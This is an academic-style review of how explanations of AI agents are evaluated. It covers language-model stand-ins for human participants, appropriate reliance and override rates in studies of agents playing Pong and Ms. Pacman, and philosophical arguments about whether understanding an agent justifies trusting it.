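Recruiting participants costs money, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one human study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied between models. *ConSim* (2025) uses models in place of users for experiments too large to run with people, and presents the results as an approximation that can motivate human studies.

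In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) report the largest test so far on explanations. They adapted five human studies for 14 models and checked whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

That result is weaker than it sounds. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three things has a rank correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. The researchers also left one text-classification task out of the average, because the models did so well without help that explanations could improve little. Two of the Claude models scored −0.5 on a task in which people used explanations to improve a classifier. None of the five studies involved a reinforcement learning agent.

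Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley explain when a model should rank two explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 60 per cent with one explanation and 50 per cent with another. A model that overestimates both by 20 points still ranks them correctly. If it overestimates the first by 5 points and the second by 20, it predicts 65 and 70 and reverses the order. The ranking stays correct as long as the model's two errors differ by less than the real gap between the explanations, but the gaps are often small. In the study they used for teaching, people scored 63.6 per cent with counterfactual explanations, 61.4 per cent with causal ones and 59.0 per cent with neither.

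False positives are a greater worry. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, such as an explanation that helps novices but not experts. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, add that language models found significant results for up to 83 per cent of effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. A simulated chess study might well have reported that placebic explanations are more satisfying than none, as its designers expected, although the real participants did not find them more satisfying.

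Language models can also differ notably from people in how they respond to slight edits that greatly change a question's meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found this even with a model trained on data from psychology experiments, and they recommend checking models against people for every new use. This caution applies to the results of Lukassen and colleagues, whose language-model readers grew more confident when they had more text, even when it came from a different case. People may react the same way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

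Hullman and colleagues distinguish between exploring and confirming. Simulated participants can expose a confusing instruction or help researchers choose which of ten explanations to test on people. To confirm an effect, researchers need human data, though they can combine it with simulated answers. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimate = average of the simulated answers to all the new questions + average difference between people and the model on the shared questions

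Suppose the model's simulated answers are right on 80 per cent of 5,000 new questions. On another 200 questions, which both the model and people answered, the model is right 78 per cent of the time and people 60 per cent. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 80 gives an estimate of 62 per cent for people on the new questions. The correction works if the 200 questions are a random sample of the same kind of questions as the 5,000. It saves money only if the model tends to be right and wrong on the same questions as people.

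*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* sensibly divides the work between simulation and people. In one of its experiments, people guess a politician's party from a speech. The researchers collected 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people, trained a simulator to predict such decisions, and used the simulator to train a model that writes explanations. They ran the final evaluation with human participants, using 300 speeches held out of training and a control group that read the speeches without explanations.

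## Measuring whether people rely on the agent when they should

Raising people's trust in an agent is a success only if the agent deserves it. Suppose a well-controlled study finds that reward bars raise trust in a Ms. Pacman agent from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale. The same increase would make people's judgment more accurate if the agent rarely makes a bad move, but less accurate if the agent keeps running into ghosts.

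### Trust that matches the agent

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a controller and still have no time to switch it on.

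People can rely on a machine too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Researchers now usually call these mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

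"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" describes three ways in which trust can match what a machine can do. Calibration is how closely trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability does. Someone's trust has poor resolution if they rate it 3.4 out of 5 for an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time and 3.6 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Specificity is whether trust varies with the task and the moment. A player with specific trust might leave the Ms. Pacman agent alone while it collects dots and watch it closely when a ghost approaches. A single trust rating at the end of a study can't detect this variation.

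A person's general readiness to trust machines is also a poor predictor of their behaviour. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when an automated system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of the system's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Appropriate reliance means relying on the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher must test people with both good and bad agents, or with one agent in states where it acts well and states where it errs, and let them take over. If the agent never errs during the test, a participant who never intervenes gets a perfect score, even if they weren't paying attention.

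Imagine an agent that errs in 20 of 100 states, and four people who supervise it:

| Person | Errors overridden | Correct actions overridden | Total overrides | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses carefully | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 | 88 |
| Overrides half of everything | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides 24 states at random | 5 of 20 (25%) | 19 of 80 (24%) | 24 | 66 |
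| Never overrides | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 | 80 |

The person who overrides half of the agent's actions intervenes most and might seem the most vigilant, but misses 10 errors, while the careful person misses 4. The person who overrides at random intervenes as often as the careful one but misses 15. The total number of interventions doesn't show these differences because it combines useful interventions with needless ones. The number of appropriate responses is also misleading, since the person who never overrides ranks second just because the agent is usually right. A study therefore has to report both how often people override the agent when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right. The gap between these rates is 70 percentage points for the careful person and roughly zero for the other three, who can't tell the agent's errors from its correct actions.

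The two mistakes are rarely equally serious. If a missed error loses 10 points and a needless override loses 1, the careful person loses 48 points, the person who overrides half of everything loses 140 and the person who never overrides loses 200. Someone who overrode every action would lose only 80, but they would effectively be playing the game without the agent. These totals assume that people make a good move when they override the agent.

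The researcher has to know which of the agent's actions are errors. The researcher can't identify them from the agent's own Q-values, because the agent normally takes the action it rates highest. Instead, the researcher can plant a fault, compare the agent with a much stronger one, or restart the game many times from the same state and see whether another move leads to a better score.

Studies of AI advice often have people answer on their own first, then see the advice and answer again. Without the first answer, a researcher can't distinguish someone who followed correct advice from someone who already knew the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found a multi-step procedure of this kind in 20 of them. The equivalent for a reinforcement learning agent is to ask people what they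 would do in a state before showing them the agent's move.

### Critical states in Pong

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, ran an early test of this sort with reinforcement learning agents. They separate two decisions: whether to use an agent at all, and when to take control from it. (The studies in which people chose a Ms. Pacman agent to play for them concerned something like the first.) In most states it hardly matters what the agent does, so Huang and colleagues proposed showing people the few where it does. They call a state critical if:

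max Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) > t

The researcher chooses the threshold t. The left-hand side estimates how much worse acting at random would be than taking the best action. The usual score for choosing clips for policy summaries subtracts the worst Q-value instead of the average, which can rank states differently. If four actions are worth 8, 8, 8 and −7, the gap between best and worst is 15, but the gap between best and average is only 3.75 because most of the actions are good. If they are worth 8, −7, −7 and −7, the gap between best and worst is still 15, but the gap between best and average rises to 11.25. Huang and colleagues' definition therefore gives higher values to states in which nearly every alternative is bad.

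They also define critical states without Q-values, as states where the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This definition works only for agents that act fairly randomly when little is at stake, so the researchers used a training method that rewards randomness as well as points. Even then, they found the Q-value definition more reliable.

A person can compare the agent's critical states with their own view of the task. If both treat a state as critical and the agent acts well there, the person can let the agent act on its own. If only the person considers a state critical, they should take over in similar states.

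The first study tested whether people draw these conclusions. It had 72 online participants in six conditions and used Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A state is critical when the ball has almost reached the agent's paddle. The researchers put the sets of critical states together by hand, so that each contained at most one flaw:

- One set was correct.
- One included a critical state in which the agent moved the wrong way.
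- One left out a critical state, which suggested that the agent would miss balls coming from above.
- Two included a state that was not critical, or only weakly so.
- In the remaining condition, people saw no states and read only that the policy won 95 per cent of the time.

Participants then looked at six states and said whether they would take control in each. They had earlier agreed that only two of the six were truly critical.

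People who saw the wrong move trusted the agent less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it, and were more likely to think it needed their help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Leaving out a critical state or adding an unnecessary one had no such effect on the ratings. People who saw these flawed sets took control somewhat more often in the two critical states, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

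People's failure to react to a missing state is worrying because an agent's critical states won't include dangers it hasn't learned about, so people have to notice that those dangers are missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is so simple, people assumed an agent that could reach a low ball could also reach a high one.

People also intervened unnecessarily. Almost half of those who saw the correct set still took control in a critical state, although they had watched the agent act correctly in a similar one. They tended to do this less than people who knew only that the agent won 95 per cent of the time. Across all six conditions, people mostly took over where the stakes were high, whether or not they had reason to think the agent would fail. Counting interventions in dangerous states would therefore have made them look like better supervisors than they were.

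### Two driving policies

The second study used trained agents. Sixty people judged two policies for steering a car down a highway, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The longer-trained policy crashed once every 700 time steps on average and the other once every 640, so their crash rates differed by only about 9 per cent. Many crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The less-trained policy also failed in a few simple situations that the other handled.

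Each participant learned about both policies from either ten critical states per policy, randomly chosen states, or a minute of continuous driving. To select the critical states, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10 per cent, sorted these into ten groups of similar states and took the most critical from each. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine states, seven of them critical.

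People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern, but the advantage of critical states was not significant, so a study that measured only trust would probably have missed the effect.

This is good evidence that critical states helped people distinguish these two policies. It is weaker evidence of appropriate reliance, because the main analysis combined all seven critical states, and the researchers name only two where the worse policy failed. Someone who was warier of that policy everywhere, including where it drove well, would therefore count as a success. In Lee and See's terms, the study demonstrates resolution but not specificity.

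People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust, which it probably was for the better policy. For the worse one, it may have meant leaving the car alone in a situation it couldn't handle. Participants only said what they would do and never had to take the wheel in time.

### Trust rises and reliance stays the same

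Far more evidence comes from AI systems that give advice on one decision at a time. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people. Participants read a short paragraph about an imaginary person and answered a multiple-choice question about that person, for which a virtual agent suggested an answer. Five of the 14 suggestions in the main part of the study were wrong, and the explanations for these supported the wrong answer. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. After each question, participants saw the correct answer.

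People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.56. But neither this rating nor the kind of explanation had a detectable effect on how often people accepted its suggestions, right or wrong. Rated explainability did correlate with the number of correct answers, but at 0.15 it accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation. (The paper's closing remarks on societal impact mention increased reliance on wrong advice, which its own results do not show.)

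With about 36 people per condition, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants also read that a different agent was advising them on each question, which was meant to stop them adjusting to any one agent. A supervisor who works with the same agent every day has a much better chance of learning its habits.

### Reasons that make wrong advice more convincing

Other studies found that explanations do change reliance, though not always for the better. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students 15 cases each. The students estimated the probability of each diagnosis before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, which was right 73.4 per cent of the time. When the advice was right, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.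 The net effect should be:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points

The paper gives 3.2, which matches the first term alone. By the same arithmetic, explanations with these effects would help on average if the advice was right more than 52 per cent of the time. But the explanations made students more willing to follow any advice and no better at telling good advice from bad. In the table of supervisors above, this corresponds to overriding fewer correct actions and fewer errors. The explanations had the largest effect on students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand, who gained 13.8 points from explanations of right advice and lost 14.4 from explanations of wrong advice.

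Silva and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were also more likely to agree with a tool that gave explanations, even when the tool was wrong. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press report from iStart, describes another experiment in which recommendations alone improved people's decisions. Adding a written rationale made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions further.

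Explanations can also make people doubt an agent that is behaving well. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, both rule-based agents that carried out a series of actions. In two of six situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the agent had done the right thing than people who read none. Shorter explanations, which only compared the action with one alternative, didn't significantly lower confidence. Winikoff suspects the full explanations were too long or complex. Winikoff considers the system trustworthy, so the doubts were misplaced, but the study didn't test whether people would have acted on them.

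Explanations have a small average effect, as we would expect if they help when advice is good and hurt when it is bad. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. Compared with AI advice alone, explained advice improved people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 per cent of the time. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no detectable difference.

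Haag measured accuracy, not reliance, so the analysis can't distinguish explanations that people ignored from explanations that helped about as much as they harmed. Silva and colleagues' results look like the first case, and Khanna and colleagues' results look like the second. Studies that measured reliance directly also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which explanations or other interventions improved appropriate reliance, five in which they made it worse, and six with no explicit effect.

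### What separates help from harm

The effect of explanations may depend on whether people find out when the advice was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, although the interval around that estimate includes zero.

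Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. In Silva and colleagues' study, participants received feedback after every question, but explanations still didn't change their reliance. Perhaps feedback helps only when people can use it to learn about one particular adviser.

The content of the explanation probably matters too. A reason for the agent's current action is an argument for accepting it. "The agent is going right to eat the pill and then two ghosts" makes the turn sound sensible whether or not the agent ever catches the ghosts. Information about the agent's weaknesses, such as "The agent often misjudges how long the ghosts will stay blue", helps people know when to pay attention. Lee and See describe several experiments that fit this idea. In one, pilots who knew that a display predicting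 aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the display and the raw data. In another, people who knew about a fault in the automation beforehand kept using it. Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human-AI performance in a dynamic control task*. The title states the result, and the task is closer to supervising an agent than answering a multiple-choice question is.

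People also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. Everyone could see the Pong paddle moving away from the ball, and that was the only flaw that clearly lowered trust. The medical students who most needed help with a diagnosis were the least able to spot a bad argument for it.

### From advice to control

Researchers can use the same two override rates for an agent that takes a sequence of actions. There is no obvious reason why a persuasive sentence would sway people less about a turn in a maze than about a diagnosis. But several features of advice studies don't carry over to such agents.

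Unlike an adviser, which waits for an answer, an agent keeps acting unless somebody stops it, so a person who is distracted or undecided relies on it by default. Someone who takes control half a second before a crash has recognised the error, but too late to prevent it. A study of control should therefore record when people intervene as well as whether they do.

Each override also changes what happens next. If one player takes over at the first junction and another doesn't, they soon face different ghosts in different places, and the agent may make 5 errors in one game and 15 in the other. Their override rates are then hard to compare. The solution is to start everyone from the same saved states, let the agent play for a few seconds and give people the chance to take over. The researcher can then calculate what an intervention was worth:

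value of an override = average score after the person takes over − average score if the agent continues

Both averages start from the same saved state. The agent can replay it as often as the researcher likes, but people learn from each attempt, so their average has to come from several people. The measure also doesn't divide actions into right and wrong, which suits reinforcement learning because many moves are only slightly worse than the best one.

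Feedback is also less informative. A student who sees the correct diagnosis learns whether the advice was good even if they rejected it, but a driver who takes the wheel never finds out whether the car would have braked. Lee and See describe a possible vicious circle in which people stop using a system they distrust and so trust it even less. Replaying the situation afterwards with the agent in control would give people the missing information, at least in a simulator.

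Finally, errors are usually much rarer in use than in a study. The careful supervisor in the table overrides 80 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of correct actions, which works well when the agent errs in a fifth of states. If the agent erred in one of every 1,000 states, the same person would interrupt about 125 correct actions for every error they caught. Most people would stop intervening long before the ratio got that high, so their override rates in a short test with frequent errors poorly predict how they would supervise a reliable agent.

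## Whether understanding an agent shows that it is trustworthy

A study can show that people understand an agent and know when to override it without showing that anyone should use it. Whether they should depends on the agent, its task and where it will work. Many researchers hope that explanations will help here too, because people who can see how an agent makes its decisions should be able to tell whether it deserves their trust. This hope is partly justified, but concluding that people should rely on an agent because they understand it requires several further assumptions, and user studies can test few of them.

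### Trust, warranted trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the agent. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define both in terms of a contract, which states what the system is supposed to do. An agent is trustworthy for a contract if it is capable of keeping to it. A person trusts the agent if they believe it is capable of this and accept the risk that it isn't. Someone with nothing to lose accepts no risk, so by this definition most ratings of trust in Ms. Pacman agents don't measure trust.

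Trust is warranted if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a team with a large budget builds both a good agent and an attractive display. Someone who trusts the agent because of the display happens to be right, but their trust is unwarranted. They would have trusted a bad agent with the same display just as much.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether people's trust in an agent depends on how good the agent is. The researcher measures people's trust, makes the agent better or worse, and measures their trust again. If people still rate their trust in a Ms. Pacman agent at 4 out of 5 after the researcher replaces it with a half-trained one, their trust doesn't depend on how well the agent plays. Huang and colleagues' comparison of two driving policies had a similar design.

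However, the test measures what Lee and See call resolution (whether trust changes with an agent's performance) but not calibration (whether the level of trust matches that performance). If an agent's error rate rises from 20 to 60 per cent and people's trust falls from 5 to 4, their trust has responded to the change, but they still trust the worse agent far too much.

### Understood but useless, opaque but dependable

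Take the Ms. Pacman agent trained to lose a life quickly, and suppose that everyone in a study identifies its goal and predicts all its moves. They understand it about as well as anyone could, and for that very reason they shouldn't let it play for them. (A programmer who wants to check the "game over" screen a thousand times could safely rely on it, which is why the contract has to be explicit.)

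Suppose nobody can explain an agent, but it survives to the time limit in all 3,000 test games, which its developers drew at random from the mazes and starting positions that players will use. The developers don't know why it turns right at the junction, but they have good evidence that it will survive in those mazes. Medicine has long relied on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain.

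People can therefore understand an agent that doesn't merit reliance, and they can have good grounds for relying on an agent they don't understand.

### Five premises between understanding and reliance

Suppose a study shows that people understand an explanation of a Ms. Pacman agent. They can say that it gives up dots for ghosts, and they can predict its turns. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, recommend thinking of understanding as a set of abilities like these, which suits researchers well because abilities are what a study can test. To conclude that the agent merits reliance, somebody has to add five premises:

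| Premise | How it might fail | What a user study can test |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | A text generator made up the reason about the ghosts | Nothing, since the test needs the agent |
| It covers the situations that matter | The agent gets trapped in dead ends, and nobody explained a dead end | Whether people notice the omission |
| The goal it reveals is acceptable | The player wants to survive, and the agent risks lives for points | Whether people identify the goal and whether they accept it |
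| The agent is competent | It chases ghosts but rarely catches them | Whether people judge its competence correctly |
| Its behaviour holds in deployment | The released game has a new maze | Whether people notice that something has changed |

The study directly tests only part of the premise about goals and the starting point that people understand the explanation. Even in those tests, the participants may not be the people who would bear the consequences. The study can test what people believe about the other premises, but someone else has to establish whether those premises are true.

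*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that many models perform very well in training and then fail in real use, for instance because conditions have changed or because the model exploited a misleading pattern in its data. The model itself may also change. In an example from *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a doctor enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. The paper cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's mental models, and their joint performance with the AI dropped sharply before it recovered. It considers the problem most acute for users who already know the system well and are confident in it. Good results in a study of the old version could therefore be a poor guide to how well those users will work with the new one.

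The premises about competence and deployment could support the conclusion without the others. If tests established that an agent does what its users want in every situation it will meet, people could reasonably rely on it even if every explanation of it were false. But nobody can test every situation. A faithful explanation gives people a reason to expect similar behaviour in untested situations, and much of the philosophical disagreement is about how strong that reason is.

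### What 300 clean states establish

Random testing can put a number on the premise about coverage. Suppose a tester draws 300 states at random from those the agent will meet, checks its move in each, and finds no failures. If the agent fails in a share p of such states, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The tester looks for the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

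If an agent's failure rate were above about 1 per cent, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 300 test states. A test with no failures in 300 states therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of states, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 states. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

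A failure rate of 1 per cent of states may still be far too high, since it would mean ten failures in a game of 1,000 moves. A tester who cares about whole games should sample whole games, as the developers of the unexplained agent did. They found no lost lives in 3,000 games, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the share of games with a lost life. Neighbouring states in a game also resemble each other, so a tester would learn much less from 300 consecutive states than from 300 states taken from different games. And if human viewers do the checking and miss a fifth of the failures, finding none in 300 states gives an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent on the failure rate instead of 1.

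The bound applies only to the distribution the tester drew from. Suppose the agent always fails when two ghosts approach from opposite sides, which happens in one state in 1,000. A random sample of 300 states will include no such state about 74 per cent of the time. The bound is still correct, because the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. But if the game's next version has narrower mazes where ghosts close in from both sides in one state in ten, the agent will fail in 10 per cent of states. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on tests extrinsic, and add that it is really trust in the evaluation. Such trust requires test cases that match the cases people will later face, and a score that measures what the contract promises.

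A policy summary made up of high-stakes moments can reveal some faults much faster than clips picked at random from the whole recording. Suppose a recording has 10,000 states and ten of them are failures, all among the 100 states with the highest importance scores. A summary of 20 clips picked at random from those 100 will include at least one failure about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for 20 clips from the whole recording.

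If the summary contains no failures, however, it provides no bound. The other 9,900 states, which probably include any dangers the agent never learned about, could not have been selected, and the agent could fail in any number of them. A tester could combine the two methods by checking all 100 high-stakes states and another 300 chosen at random from the rest. If none of them contained a failure, the bound of about 1 per cent would cover the whole recording.

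### Reasons as a ground for trust

People usually expect experts to give reasons for their advice, and it seems natural to expect the same from machines. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when a person gains it by understanding a system's true reasoning and finding that it matches their idea of good reasoning. They compare the system to a doctor who cites respectable studies. Reasons also apply to new cases in a way that test results do not. A player who knows that the agent heads for pills only when ghosts are near can form an expectation about how it will act in an untested maze.

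Intrinsic trust requires a person to judge whether the agent's reasoning makes sense. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialised task and still have no idea whether the branches make sense. Experts have ideas about this, but their ideas are sometimes wrong. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. The surgeons' reasoning was easy to understand and matched what other surgeons believed, so it would have passed the test for intrinsic trust.

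Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that trust involves a decision to act, which depends on a person's goals, resources and willingness to take risks. Two people given the same accurate system and the same clear explanation may reasonably make different decisions. Páez concludes that "there is no simple correlation between explanation and trust".

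### Reliability as enough

Some philosophers think that people can do without explanations if they know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if the machine is reliable, but is just luck if it isn't.

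Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real system.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways produce the same result.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself.

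The theory is about beliefs, but it is easy to adapt to an agent's actions. Developers could compare their simulator with the real game, train several agents by different methods to see whether they all turn right at the junction, and keep a record of how the agent performs. They could do all of this without knowing why the agent turns right. However, Durán and Formanek require each source of evidence to be reliable too, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of requirements ends.

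Reliabilism requires more than a high score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that a person's face can justify believing they are a criminal. Durán's indicators of reliability include technical performance, sound scientific practice and the judgement of the communities concerned. The additional indicators make the theory more plausible but harder to apply, since Durán gives no formula for weighing a good score against bad science.

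In medicine, the argument for reliability is also a moral one, because insisting on an interpretable system when an opaque one diagnoses more accurately will lead to avoidable deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that several authors have therefore suggested that a preference for interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". They respond that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have to take this preference into account, since patients don't benefit from an accurate system that their doctors refuse to use.

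*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* gives what is probably the better reply, that a system doesn't have a single reliability. It may diagnose more accurately than doctors across the whole population but less accurately in one town, in one ethnic group or among patients with one disease, and there is often no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. A player faces the same problem when they know that an agent survives longer than people on average and have to decide whether to overrule it at a particular junction with two ghosts.

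An explanation can help here by showing how to group cases according to how often the model is right. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but more often for some kinds of case than others. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time in one half of the cases and 10 per cent in the other. Someone who learns from an explanation how to tell the halves apart can follow the model in the first half and do the opposite in the second, and will be right 90 per cent of the time even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Sufficiently detailed tests would reveal the same pattern, but the testers would have to think of dividing the cases that way.

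### Simplified accounts that are true enough

Other philosophers value understanding for its own sake and ask whether a simplified explanation can provide it. Páez argues that explanations in the traditional philosophical sense have to be true, and that nobody can give a true explanation of a neural network's individual decisions. Understanding doesn't require as much accuracy. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel routes, but as long as its lines, stations and intersections are right, passengers understand the network better with it than with an accurate survey.

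Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the same idea to answer what Fleisher calls the rationalization objection, that a simple model standing in for a network can't explain it because the model works differently and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies that science is full of such models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, leaves out the interactions between gas molecules, but it is accurate enough in a wide range of conditions, and students who learn it understand something new about gases. Because the law sets the interactions to zero, students also learn that these hardly matter in those conditions.

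Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, examines what scientists can learn about the world from opaque models. In Sullivan's view, opacity alone need not prevent understanding, and the main problem is uncertainty about the link between the model and the thing it represents. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, summarises Sullivan as saying that a model with an uncertain link offers only a "how-possibly" explanation. A decision tree that nobody has checked against the agent it imitates fits this description well, since it shows one way the agent could be choosing its moves.

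The best reply to this group is that physicists know where the gas law fails, while people who read a simplified account of an agent usually don't know where it fails. The imaginary tree that agreed with a Ms. Pacman agent in 98 per cent of states is simple and leaves out minor factors, but it is wrong about whether the agent dodges ghosts, which is what a player most needs to know. Fleisher acknowledges that mere distortions can also make a model simpler, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Páez requires a simplified model to be as faithful as possible and its limitations to be fully disclosed. For an agent, that would mean providing the tree with a list of the situations where it disagrees with the network.

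*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of an opaque system and make doctors and AI more accurate together. Neither benefit shows that the system is trustworthy, because someone can understand what a system does without knowing whether its safeguards work.

### When the search for an explanation fails

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, reverse the usual order and argue that people sometimes need trust because they can't get an explanation. In their model, the explainer has a network of N concepts, K of which the listener shares. To explain something new, the explainer has to find one of the shared concepts and build from there. If the explainer tries concepts one at a time with no idea which are shared, the expected number of attempts is:

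N / (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts, an explanation takes 100 attempts on average if the two share nine concepts and ten if they share 99. Time is the only obstacle because everyone in the model is honest, motivated and rational, and the listener accepts any explanation that starts from a shared concept.

The model also implies a point at which the listener should give up. Suppose the listener at first considers every possible amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success, and each failure makes a large overlap less likely. The chance of success falls to 1 in 3 after one failure and to 1 in 11 after nine. If an explanation is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, a rational listener will have stopped by then, even though dozens of the remaining concepts might have worked.

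Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for understanding, because people who accept a claim on trust can't adapt it to new situations or pass it on properly. They also worry that people will come to trust language models because the models give compelling but spurious explanations, and will then ask for fewer explanations.

However, the model probably exaggerates how often explanation has to fail. A good human teacher asks what the student already knows instead of searching at random, and a system could do the same. The paper also leaves largely unexplored a third option, which is to test the agent. A player who can't follow any explanation of the Ms. Pacman agent can still look at its results in 3,000 games. Needing to trust somebody is not evidence that the agent is trustworthy, but test results can provide some evidence when there isn't enough time to explain the agent.

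Most people can't run or judge such tests. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* says that it is unreasonable to expect ordinary people subject to a model's decisions to evaluate its reliability, and that developers and the authorities who use the model have to demonstrate that it is reliable. The public then has to trust the testers, a more familiar problem than trusting a neural network.

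### Finding a fault that the score conceals

A faithful explanation can be much stronger evidence against an agent than for it. One explanation that reveals an unacceptable goal or a blind spot is enough to show that the agent isn't trustworthy for the task, but even after a hundred explanations that reveal nothing wrong, we still don't know what the agent does in the cases nobody explained.

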